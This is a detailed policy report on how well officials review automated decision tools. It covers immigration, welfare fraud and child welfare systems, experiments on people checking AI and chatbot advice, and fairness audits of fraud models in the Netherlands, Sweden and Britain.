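In 2014 Poland introduced a tool that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the tool shut many people out of employment programmes and gave them no right of appeal. A clerk interviewed each person and chose from preset answers. A question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 options, according to HIIG, a research institute in Berlin. The tool put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

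Clerks could change a profile but rarely did. The rules made it difficult to change anyone's category, so the low rate doesn't show that clerks agreed with the tool. Clerks also entered the answers themselves, so a clerk who wanted a different profile could have picked a different answer without it being counted as an override.

The digital rights group Fundacja Panoptykon collected statistics from 100 labour offices, interviewed officials and unemployed people, and called for a right of appeal. Appeals would also have produced some evidence about accuracy, because a second person would have looked at the disputed profiles.

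### American detention decisions

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) detains some immigrants while it tries to deport them. In 2012 its parent department adopted a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment, which recommended whether to detain or release each person. *Punishing with Impunity* (Koulish and Evans, 2022) reports that the department hoped to reduce detention by limiting it to people who were dangerous or likely to flee.

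ICE officers overrode the tool's recommendations to release people well over half the time but almost never overrode its recommendations to detain them, according to the law article *Risk Assessment as Policy*. The article suggests that officers may have lacked the independence to release people. In one study of similar tools in American criminal courts, judges overrode more than half of the recommendations to detain.

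The tool's recommendations then moved closer to officers' preferences. Koulish (2019), in *The Human Factor*, analysed 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016 and concluded that those preferences explained changes to the tool. Koulish and Evans found that the tool recommended release or bond for fewer and fewer categories of people. In June 2017 the Trump administration stopped it from recommending release at all, even for the lowest-risk immigrants, according to *Disappearance of Discretionary Detention*. The department said it had made the change to match an executive order on border security, Defense One (2018) reported. An officer who wanted to release someone now had to override the tool manually, according to the NYCLU, a civil liberties group that took ICE to court.

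Removing a tool's option to recommend release can lower the override rate without changing any decisions. Suppose the tool recommends releasing 100 people out of 1,000, and officers release 40 of them and detain everyone else. They have overridden the tool in 60 cases, or 6%. If the agency removes the release option and officers release the same 40 people, the override rate falls to 4%. Officers and the software appear to agree more, but the same 960 people are detained. In practice, officers might release fewer than 40, because each release now takes extra work and exposes the officer to more blame.

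In later years, officers rarely went against advice to detain. ICE released 11,754 of the 339,478 people whom the tool recommended detaining in the financial years 2022 and 2023, or about 3%, according to HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG*. The tool had rated nearly all of those released a high flight risk, but only 328 a high risk to public safety. The department's inspector general examined 266 of these releases and found that officers had not sufficiently justified 190.

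A poorly documented release can still be the right decision. The inspector general drew that sample only from releases against the tool's advice, so it cannot show whether officers justified detentions any better. Mistaken detentions are also much harder to discover than mistaken releases, because ICE learns when someone it released disappears but never finds out that someone it detained would have attended every hearing.

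### Two British tools

Britain's Home Office used a "streaming tool" from at least 2015 to grade visa applications red, amber or green. It dropped the tool on 7 August 2020 after two campaign groups began a legal challenge, according to Euronews' *UK to stop using racist visa algorithm after legal challenge* (2020). Officials examined the applications after the tool had graded them, Civil Service World reported in *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*. Because the tool only graded applications, officials had no automated decision to overrule.

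The colour could still affect the decision. According to the challengers' barristers in Monckton Chambers' *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020), applicants of "suspect" nationalities received higher risk scores, and officials then examined their applications more intensively, with more scepticism and for longer. The government did not accept these allegations when it agreed to redesign the process.

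If the barristers are right, the colour ratings would have seemed more accurate than they were, for much the same reason as the Dutch monitoring list did. Officials who look harder at applications rated red will find more reasons to refuse them, even if those applicants are no different from the others.

Another Home Office tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases, began as a pilot in 2016 and recommends which enforcement action officials should consider next. According to the ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, the Home Office says that staff accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. But PPC Land's *UK Home Office faces complaint over secretive immigration algorithms* reports that training materials require caseworkers to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The campaign group Privacy International complained to the regulator about this tool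 and another in August 2025 (summarised in its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government*).

Asking caseworkers to explain rejections can help managers find faults in the tool. The American inspector general similarly recommended that ICE officers document their reasons, especially when they depart from the tool's recommendation. But if only rejections need a reason, a caseworker with 30 recommendations left at the end of the day has an incentive to accept them all. The Home Office could reduce this incentive by also requiring a reason for a random tenth of acceptances. It would then learn whether caseworkers can explain why they agreed.

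### Michigan's fraud findings with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency has published error rates for decisions made by software alone and for decisions that also involved staff. Its software, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live in October 2013. It flagged claims for possible fraud and sent the claimants a questionnaire. Anyone who didn't return it or chose certain multiple-choice answers got a fraud finding, according to the appeal ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (FindLaw). The agency stopped making automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Staff had warned its director that the system was finding fraud too often, according to *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan).

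The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that claimants had not appealed. It reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 that the computer had started and then referred to an investigator, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The often-quoted 93% error rate comes from an earlier, partial review of 22,427 automatic findings, which the Associated Press (2017) reported. Most people whose findings the agency reversed had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat, which matters because a fraud finding carried a penalty.

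The two groups of cases were probably different from the start, so investigators may not have halved the error rate. The state had specified that MiDAS should decide automatically when someone did not reply. The cases with staff involvement also included contact with the claimant, according to the agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The computer therefore probably decided more of the cases in which nobody had heard the claimant's side.

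That difference could explain the whole gap in error rates. Suppose a fraud finding is wrong 90% of the time when the claimant never replied and 40% when the claimant did, whether the computer or an investigator makes it. If nine-tenths of the computer's cases and one-tenth of the investigators' cases involved people who never replied, the error rates would be 85% and 45%, even though the investigators had done nothing to improve accuracy.

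Investigators may also have contributed more than the figures suggest, because the review covered only cases that ended in a fraud penalty. It would have left out any flagged case that an investigator closed after realising the claimant was honest.

Investigators also made one of the software's worst mistakes, which was to average a person's wages over a whole quarter. Robodebt made the same mistake over a longer period. Partway through its review, the agency had reversed 47.5% of the staff-involved findings it had checked, and 72% of those reversals were of findings based on averaged wages, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The agency reversed only about 13% of the findings it checked for any other reason. Some of the people whose wages were averaged may really have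 under-reported their earnings, because the agency reversed those findings unless an employer supplied weekly figures.

The agency had adopted averaging on a consultancy's advice, for cases where the employer did not respond and the claimant had no credible record of earnings. An investigator who followed that policy would have repeated the mistake, as Robodebt's staff did.

### A software fault in Allegheny County

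The best evidence that staff can recognise a tool's mistakes comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that scores each report from 1 to 20, based on the chance that a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. If the risk of placement is high enough, the tool labels the report a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

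For a time, faulty database queries gave the tool zeros in place of some facts about families, so it sometimes showed the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the correct data to recalculate the scores for 11,802 reports, then compared them with the scores workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Most errors were small, but some were large enough to add or remove the mandatory label.

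Workers often noticed when a score was too low. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the reports that should have had a higher score and around 30% of the others. They investigated reports that deserved the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low. After the tool arrived, they investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the label, up from 58%, so they were not simply ignoring it.

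The outcomes of the investigations suggest that the workers were right. Within the same band of scores, the social workers who visited opened a case for more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were less good at spotting false alarms. They closed 34% of all reports that the tool labelled mandatory, and 43% of those it labelled mandatory by mistake. They overrode the tool more often when it was wrong, but still investigated most of the families it had mislabelled. Some of those families may have needed a visit for other reasons.

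The study counts a score as "correct" if it matches what the tool would have produced with the right data. Its results therefore show that workers could make up for missing data, not that they could beat a tool that was working properly. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) tried to make that second comparison in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities"* and got two different answers. In their first analysis, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children, and workers using the tool were right for 46.5%. After the county sent them better data, which among other things identified individual children more reliably, the tool's figure fell to 48.4% and the workers' rose to 50.4%.

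Even clean data would not settle whether workers were right to overrule the tool, because the researchers had to judge them by the outcomes the tool predicts. A hotline worker may send an investigator to a home with no food without expecting the child to end up in foster care. An investigation can also lead to a placement that would not otherwise have happened, which makes the prediction look correct.

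Both analyses supported their finding about race. In the better data, following the tool alone would have meant investigating 67.9% of Black children and 50.0% of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. Workers using the tool investigated 50.2% and 43.1%, a gap of 7.1 points. Part of the difference between these gaps may come from the researchers' assumption that following the tool alone would mean investigating more children than workers did. But even the mandatory label, which applied to far fewer children, had a gap of 11.7 points, so workers do seem to have reduced the disparity.

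### A randomised trial in Colorado

A similar tool in a Colorado county has had a more rigorous test. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports to investigate. For about half of families, chosen at random, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted whether a child would be removed from home. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, used hospital records to follow 4,681 children.

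Children had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries when the team could see their score. The teams achieved this without investigating more families overall or more of the children with high scores. The score seems to have prompted them to think harder about the family's history and what had changed.

The results for children with the top score of 20 provide an almost direct test of whether staff disagreed with the tool in the right cases. When teams that had not seen the score chose not to investigate such children, the children went on to suffer far more harm than average (almost 0.6 standard deviations above it, on an index built from hospital visits). The figure was only about 0.1 when teams had seen the score, so those teams were better at recognising which high-scoring children could safely go without a visit. The evidence for this small group is only suggestive (p = 0.07), and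 the trial's main result on harm was only just statistically significant.

Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the county had simply investigated the children with the highest scores. Even under assumptions that favoured the tool, this approach did no better than the teams using the tool, although the difference was not statistically significant.

### Conditions for useful disagreement

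Staff in both American counties had information that the tool lacked. Allegheny's hotline workers heard the call and could open the county's records, which still held the correct facts when the score was wrong. Colorado's tool left out the current allegation, so the team always had something to add. A Michigan investigator with only a quarterly wage figure, by contrast, had nothing to check the average against.

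Allegheny's workers had also learned to read those records before the county introduced the tool. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. If not, the county could slowly lose its ability to catch errors as experienced staff leave, and a steady override rate would not reveal the loss.

More time per case probably helps as well. The benefits in Colorado were concentrated in difficult cases, including the quarter or so that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. Teams may have talked longer because those cases were hard, so this does not prove that longer discussions lead to better decisions, but a team with two minutes per family could not have had such discussions.

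Formal authority to overrule the software did not ensure that officials used it. ICE officers could release people whom the tool recommended detaining, but hardly ever did, and Michigan's investigators worked under a policy that endorsed averaging. Australia's aged care assessors lost even the power to change a funding level.

The effort of disagreeing seems to matter less when staff have good information and real authority. Allegheny's workers needed a supervisor's approval to close mandatory cases and still closed a third of them. Some may have accepted the software's recommendation to avoid asking for approval, but the study cannot show how many. The offices differ in so many ways that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one condition, which is easier in laboratory experiments.

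Other agencies could repeat the Allegheny study with little effort. Software faults are common, and after fixing one, an agency can rerun the affected cases and check whether staff had overruled the wrong results more often than the right ones. To do this, it needs records of what the software originally showed and what the official decided.

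## What do experiments show about people who check automated advice?

In an experiment, researchers usually know the right answer to each case, which the records from Allegheny and Michigan could only approximate. They can also decide at random who sees good advice, bad advice or none. If the people who saw bad advice do worse than those who saw none, the advice is the likely cause. Experiments are less realistic, though, because participants are often volunteers judging short written scenarios, and nobody loses a benefit if a participant gets one wrong.

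### Do people trust a machine more than an expert?

In 2023, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published three experiments they had run in the Netherlands. Participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence about the teacher. The researchers told some participants that an algorithm had made the prediction and others that a human expert had. In two of the experiments, with 605 and 904 people, participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert, so the researchers reported no evidence of automation bias.

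That test defines automation bias more narrowly than usual. If 60% of participants had accepted the algorithm's doubtful prediction and 60% had accepted the expert's, the test would have found no automation bias, even though most people had accepted doubtful advice. The result counts against the idea that people defer to software because it looks neutral, but it does not show that they check software well.

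The experiment with 904 people also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. The researchers call this tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype selective adherence. Participants showed it with the human expert's advice too. If officials behave this way, an agency could have a reasonable overall override rate while its staff correct the software's mistakes for some groups and not others.

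The third experiment used the same design with 1,345 civil servants. It again found no automation bias, but it did not replicate the finding of selective adherence. The researchers ran it shortly after the childcare benefits scandal and suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment changed both the date and the kind of participant, so professional habits could also explain the result. Some civil servants may also have been careful about how they answered a survey on a subject in the news, or the earlier finding may have been a fluke. After one positive result and one failure to replicate, selective adherence among officials is a reasonable worry but is not established.

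In a follow-up, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers' biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, Busuioc and Alon-Barkat set out to test whether people are less selective when they are held accountable for their decisions. Earlier research, summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues, found that social accountability reduces automation bias, so there is some reason to expect that they are.

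### Professionals who knew the software could discriminate

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger test of whether human oversight prevents discrimination, which Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In 2023 they recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic and played a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had done.

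About a third of the professionals decided alone. Another third got advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed how each characteristic raised or lowered an applicant's grade. The researchers told people with the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory model as the fair one. Those who decided alone favoured women, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men and discriminated against Italians. The fair model removed the gender gap but did not reduce bias by nationality. EU Policy Lab (2025), the Commission's own summary, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

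These professionals often rejected the advice. Even when the model graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more money by following either model every time. The advice still turned a preference for women into a preference for men, so a high override rate does not prove that a tool has little influence.

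Gaudeul and colleagues also conclude that people followed the discriminatory model more often when it shared their preferences. Their data fit a simpler explanation than selective adherence. Someone who prefers German applicants will often agree with a model that prefers Germans, even without looking at its advice. Participants' own preferences affected their choices by about the same amount with advice as without it.

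Reviewers in the experiment could add little because, unlike Allegheny's hotline workers, they saw only the facts the model had. They were also paid for picking good performers, not for avoiding discrimination. But they could have discounted the model's bias without extra facts by ignoring the lines for gender and nationality and comparing the rest. In follow-up interviews and workshops with 13 of the reviewers, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the model.

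### When a chatbot gives a caseworker the wrong answer

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 125 caseworkers at non-profit organisations in Los Angeles, who help people apply for food assistance but do not decide their claims. The researchers gave each caseworker 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about the programme's rules. A control group of 31 answered without the chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with each question, and the researchers fixed in advance how many would be wrong, from none to 21.

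The chatbot helped on average. Caseworkers scored 49% alone and 70% with suggestions. But the averages hide what happened when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers compared answers to the 35 questions for which at least some caseworkers had seen a wrong suggestion:

| Difficulty | Correct answers with no suggestion | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion | Chatbot accuracy needed to break even |
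|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% | 81% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% | 56% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% | 17% |

The last column follows from the other three. On easy questions, a correct suggestion raises caseworkers' accuracy by about 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowers it by about 45, so the chatbot must be right more than four times as often as it is wrong to improve accuracy overall. On hard questions, it helps even if most of its suggestions are wrong, because caseworkers knew few of the answers themselves.

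The figures for easy questions are the least certain. There were only four such questions, and the researchers classed them as easy because the control group did well on them, which probably makes that group's 75% a little too high. But the drop to 30% is still too large to dismiss, and it means many caseworkers gave up an answer they would have got right.

The caseworkers could not tell accurate chatbots from inaccurate ones. The correlation between their chatbot's perceived and actual accuracy was 0.04, or almost zero. They reported following about 70% of suggestions, and how often they agreed with the chatbot did not vary significantly with its accuracy. As a result, they also rejected a lot of good advice. Caseworkers whose chatbot was 96% to 100% accurate scored 76%, so they would have done about 20 points better by copying every answer.

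A caseworker who follows advice 70% of the time, whatever its quality, provides very little review. Better models would reduce the harm by giving fewer wrong suggestions, but they would not make people better at spotting the remaining errors.

### Which remedies help reviewers catch errors?

Explanations are the most popular remedy, but simple ones can backfire. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) cites several experiments in which explanations made people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. A fluent explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and a language model's explanation may not reflect how it reached the answer. People may also avoid explanations. *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough* (Rand, 2026) describes an experiment in which participants acting as lending officers often chose not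 to learn why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another.

Reviewers seem to do better when they are given evidence they can check. Worledge and colleagues built an assistant for a Los Angeles court that handles debt cases in which the defendant has not responded. It uses language models to check whether a case meets each legal requirement, and it highlights the supporting lines in the original documents. In a controlled study, 66 law students reviewed real case files. Averaged across requirements, students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster than those without it. Errors fell by as much as 62% on some requirements that involved a lot of searching.

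This is the best evidence here that an aid can make legal review more accurate, but the study compared the whole assistant with no assistant, so the students might have done as well with accurate recommendations and no citations. *Building a Better Lawyer* (Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues, 2025) tested two kinds of help separately in an experiment with 206 law students. Some received AI summaries of legal complaints, and others received the complaints with AI highlighting. Highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, according to Worledge and colleagues, while summaries improved neither speed nor quality. Highlighting keeps the reader in the original document, where a mistake is easier to notice, although the experiment's main result was about speed.

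Citations can also raise trust without improving accuracy, and they help only if someone opens them. Gosciak and colleagues note earlier work in which citations increased people's reported trust, and they are still testing whether citations help caseworkers get more answers right.

Warnings have a weaker record. Gosciak and colleagues found limited evidence in earlier research that they work, and some risk that they also discourage people from following accurate advice. The professionals in the Commission's experiment received a specific warning about discrimination but still followed the model. Everyone who used the discriminatory model had seen the warning, so it may have helped a little, but not enough to make people treat the two models differently.

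*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews two experiments in which some or all participants answered before seeing an AI's advice. Buçinca and colleagues asked people to make nutrition decisions with AI suggestions, some of which were wrong. They tried several designs meant to make people think harder, including one that asked for an answer before showing the AI's. Together, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. Bo and colleagues had everyone answer difficult questions alone, then see a language model's advice and answer again. Disclaimers and similar aids made people rely less on wrong advice, but generally didn't make them better at telling when to rely on it. In some conditions, people became more confident after they had wrongly followed or rejected the advice.

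*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested related designs on people checking AI-written drafts. Most differences in how often people missed errors were not statistically significant.

Deciding before seeing the automated advice probably helps most when the reviewer already knows the subject. On the easy food assistance questions, three-quarters of the caseworkers' own answers were right, so writing down an answer first would have given them a reason to question a wrong suggestion. On the hard questions, nearly four in five of their own answers were wrong, and anyone who stuck to a first answer would have lost most of the chatbot's benefit.

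Training can change how people use a tool. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. One group got an AI legal assistant and training in how to use it, another got the assistant and a general course on technology and law, and the third got only the general course. Judges trained to use the assistant used it about four times as much as those who got it with the general course. They also used it more for improving and summarising text and less for open-ended legal questions, where answers take more work to verify.

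That is a sensible way to avoid errors. Courts with more of these specially trained judges also resolved more cases, and their appeal rates fell slightly. But the study judged decisions by appeal rates and writing quality, which don't show whether the judges caught more of the assistant's mistakes. People don't always appeal wrong decisions, as Robodebt showed.

### From volunteers to officials with a quota

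Few of these experiments recreate the pressure of an office with a backlog. Studies summarised by De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that time pressure and complex tasks may increase over-reliance, so an official with a quota may do worse than a volunteer. The caseworkers in Los Angeles did work quickly, though, taking a median of 37 seconds a question with the chatbot and 38 without it. Of these caseworkers, 37% failed a check on whether they were reading the instructions closely.

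Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the problem. Gosciak and colleagues asked caseworkers not to look anything up, whereas at work they could open the policy manual. Only 4% of the caseworkers said they were very familiar with the material. Officials who know a case well may tend not to follow automated advice. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How do human child welfare workers respond to machine generated risk scores*, found that caseworkers were unlikely to change their decisions to match the scores. The workers said their decisions differed because the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history and lacked context.

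A short experiment also cannot show how months of mostly correct advice affect a reviewer, who may stop checking the advice or stop using the tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* evaluated a chatbot for benefits caseworkers, including in a 14-week pilot in Los Angeles, and found that use tended to decline.

Working conditions can be very different from those in a study. Worledge and colleagues say that their students had more time and resources than the debt court's staff. Case files there average about 55 pages. The court's research attorneys spend an average of four minutes on a case and must verify more than a dozen requirements, which leaves at most 20 seconds for each. The researchers audited 188 cases that the court had decided for the debt collector and found that 4% had defects serious enough that the collector should not have won. An assistant that points to the right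 page could help these attorneys a great deal, but in 20 seconds they would be unlikely to notice if it had missed another relevant page.

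## What have audits of welfare fraud models found?

In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong advice and count how many people follow it. Auditors of a fraud model already in use have only the agency's records, in which a claim usually counts as wrong because an official decided it was. Auditors can learn a lot about the model from those records, but much less about the officials.

### How to audit a fraud model

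Suppose an agency pays two groups of 10,000 people, and 200 claims in each group are wrong. Its tool produces these results:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Claims flagged | 1,000 | 400 |
| Wrong claims among them | 120 | 100 |
| Honest people flagged | 880 | 300 |
| Share of all honest people flagged | 9.0% | 3.1% |
| Share of flags that were right | 12% | 25% |

An auditor can start by comparing the flagged claims with a random sample. The tool flagged 1,400 claims, of which 220, or about 16%, were wrong. A random sample of 1,400 claims would have contained about 28 wrong ones, so the tool did nearly eight times better than chance. On this comparison alone, the agency could report a success.

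Comparing false positives shows that an honest person in group A is almost three times as likely to face an investigation as one in group B, although the two groups make mistakes equally often. The auditor needs the random sample for this step too, because the flagged claims alone include more incorrect claims from group A (120 against 100), which could suggest that group A deserves the extra attention.

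The auditor should also find out how the agency chose the cases it used to train the model. If officials investigated group A more often in the past, for example because neighbours sent in more tips about its members, the model may flag the group more often for that reason alone. This could happen with the Dutch monitoring list.

All these checks assume that somebody correctly decided which flagged claims were wrong. To test that, the agency would need a quality-assurance sample.

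### Rotterdam's model, run by outsiders

From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, and each year it investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to release the training data because of privacy concerns, but accidentally included it in the code behind some charts.

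The journalists could therefore run the model themselves. To isolate the effect of gender, they made two copies of the data, listed everyone as a man in one and as a woman in the other, and compared the scores. Women were 1.25 times as likely as otherwise identical men to score above the threshold for investigation. People with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to exceed the threshold as people with good Dutch. When the journalists combined several characteristics, they found that a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to exceed it as a single Dutch man.

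The training data also had too few young people. It contained only 52 people under 27, while a representative set of that size would have had about 880. Yet age influenced the score more than anything else, and young people got the highest scores.

These results show whom the model rated as higher risk, but the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations, so the journalists could not compare false positives between groups. A group can score higher because its members break the rules more often, or because officials investigated them more closely in the past.

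Rotterdam accepted the findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. The city had changed the model's variables four times before suspending the model in 2021. But the code contained a test for whether the model selected too many people from particular groups, and the city confirmed that nobody had used that test.

*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that auditors could have found the bias before launch by reading the list of variables. The list included obvious warning signs, such as language courses, neighbourhood and partner history. The Rotterdam Court of Audit, a local watchdog, used the variables to identify fluency in Dutch as a possible source of discrimination. However, a list cannot show how much each variable affects the score. Being single barely changed the score, although it sounds important to the profile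 of a single mother.

Nobody tested the investigators, whose past findings were used to train the model to identify fraud. The model's 315 inputs also included caseworkers' subjective notes, including comments on people's appearance. Officials' prejudices could therefore affect both who got a high score and whether the investigation then seemed to confirm it.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

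Amsterdam wanted its model, Smart Check, to flag fewer welfare applications for investigation while catching more incorrect ones, and to avoid bias. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them a protected characteristic such as gender or ethnic background. An application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home.

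The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts reinvestigated the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one.

To correct this, the city gave more weight in training to Western applicants whose applications had deserved investigation and to non-Western applicants whose applications had not, and less weight to the opposite cases. On the old applications, the gap between the two groups almost disappeared.

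The city then used the corrected model on all new applications from June to August 2023, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners. It also wrongly flagged women 22% more often than men. The model led to more investigations than the old process, and these were hardly more likely to find a problem. The city shelved the project that November.

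Part of the failure probably came from a threshold that was too low for ordinary applicants. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas the city's caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of recipients. A higher threshold would have reduced the number of investigations but might not have removed the new bias. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from earlier ones, and chance may have affected the results because the pilot lasted only three months.

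The project overview on openresearch.amsterdam instead states that the pilot did well on its chosen measures and that the city council stopped it because of concerns about bias and personal data. Those concerns may well have mattered, but the city's own figures, which Lighthouse Reports published, make it hard to call the pilot a success.

Amsterdam also had to decide what "fair" meant. These are the results of its original model on four common measures:

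| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three measures suggest bias against foreigners, and the last suggests bias against the Dutch. The city chose to equalise the second measure to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

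Some conflict between these measures is unavoidable when one group actually has more wrong claims. Suppose 400 of 10,000 claims are wrong in one group and 200 of 10,000 in another. In both groups, the tool catches half of the wrong claims, and a fifth of its flags are right. It therefore flags 1,000 people in the first group, including 800 honest people (8.3% of them), and 500 in the second, including 400 honest people (4.1%). The flags are equally reliable, but an honest person in the first group is twice as likely to get one. Better data might reduce both kinds of error, but unless the tool is perfect, somebody has to choose which inequality to accept.

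Amsterdam examined human decisions more closely than the other agencies did, because it also measured bias in how caseworkers had previously chosen applications to investigate. Caseworkers had wrongly sent women for investigation more often than men, but seem to have wrongly sent foreigners slightly less often than Dutch citizens. The city did not test the investigators for bias in the same way. It treated their judgements as correct, although it admitted that these labels were open to subjective interpretation.

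### Sweden's random sample

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to check among those claiming benefit for staying home with a sick child. The Social Insurance Inspectorate, which supervises the agency, had data on cases from 2017 that the model had selected and others that the agency had picked at random. In 2018 it concluded that the model, as then designed, did not treat people equally. The agency rejected the analysis as flawed.

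In 2024, journalists, including some who had examined Rotterdam's model, published an analysis of the inspectorate's data. They found that the model wrongly flagged women, people with a foreign background, low earners and people without a degree more often than others. The agency would not disclose how the model worked.

The random cases make this audit stronger evidence of unequal errors than the Rotterdam experiment was. But the journalists had to rely on the agency's investigators to say which parents had made a mistake, so it did not test human review either.

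### Britain's audit of its own model

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) audits the model that it uses to screen requests for Universal Credit advances. Its fairness assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. For each group it calculates how often the model referred people to a caseworker, and how often the caseworker then refused the request, which the department counts as a correct referral. It expresses both as a ratio to a comparison group:

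| Group | Comparison group | Referral rate | Share of referrals refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |

The department's test is too easy to pass because it treats a result as good if both ratios are on the same side of 1. Couples pass because both of their ratios are below 1, even though the model referred them almost as often as single people and caseworkers confirmed those referrals only a quarter as often.

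Whether the model treated non-UK nationals equally depends on the measure. Caseworkers refused about the same share of referrals for non-UK nationals as for UK nationals, so the flags were about equally reliable for both groups. But the model was clearly unequal by Amsterdam's measure, which compares how often each group is wrongly referred. If it refers non-UK nationals 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and those referrals are no more likely to be right, it must also wrongly refer them at least 2.27 times as often.

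The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns of discrimination", kept using the model and promised to retrain it. It based this partly on having human review as a safeguard and partly on the model's advantage over random selection. But it told MPs that the model had directly saved only a small sum, less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 refused requests (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). It did not say what the model had cost to build and run, and it credited its other controls with preventing far more fraud.

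The assessment was also limited to one of the characteristics that equality law protects, age, because too few of the referred claimants had answered the department's optional equality questions. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have created systems that nobody can test for discrimination. The department could collect some of the missing data by surveying a random sample of the people it refers.

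An earlier analysis, from February 2024, found statistically significant disparities for every characteristic it examined, including disability and marital status, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis through a freedom of information request. The department had previously said that its fairness work raised no "immediate concerns" but had not published the results, according to the charity's *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*.

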